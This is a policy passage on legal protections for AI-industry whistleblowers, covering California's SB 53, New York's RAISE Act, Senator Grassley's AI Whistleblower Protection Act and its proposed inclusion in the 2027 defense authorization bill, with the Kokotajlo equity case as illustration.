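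California's SB 53 forbids contracts that stop employees from reporting catastrophic risks to state or federal authorities. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. But these rules protect only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes late amendments for narrowing the group. An engineer outside this group who discovered a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers reports of lawbreaking. New York left whistleblower protections out of the final RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. However, the state's general labor law also covers reports of some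 dangers that are not illegal.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A bipartisan bill would fill part of the gap. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. It would protect AI workers who report security vulnerabilities, violations of law, or substantial and specific dangers to public safety, public health or national security. It would also stop companies from using agreements that workers signed beforehand to force whistleblower disputes into private arbitration.

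Sayidali and her co-authors illustrate the need with the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024. He risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The authors consider Grassley's bill the strongest proposal so far, though they think it doesn't address some of the pressures on AI workers.

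Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* shows no progress on the bill since it went to a Senate committee on May 15, 2025. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered an amendment to the annual defense bill that has nearly the same text but also covers contractors. This gave the proposal a better chance of becoming law, because Congress passes a defense bill every year. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version. If the final bill leaves the amendment out, its sponsors will have to start again in the new Congress in January.

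The act would help most with dangers in commercial models, where an employee can describe the whole problem to the government. Banning retaliation does not by itself permit anyone to reveal classified information, so a researcher with a security clearance who worried about a military deployment would still have to find an authorized official willing to listen.
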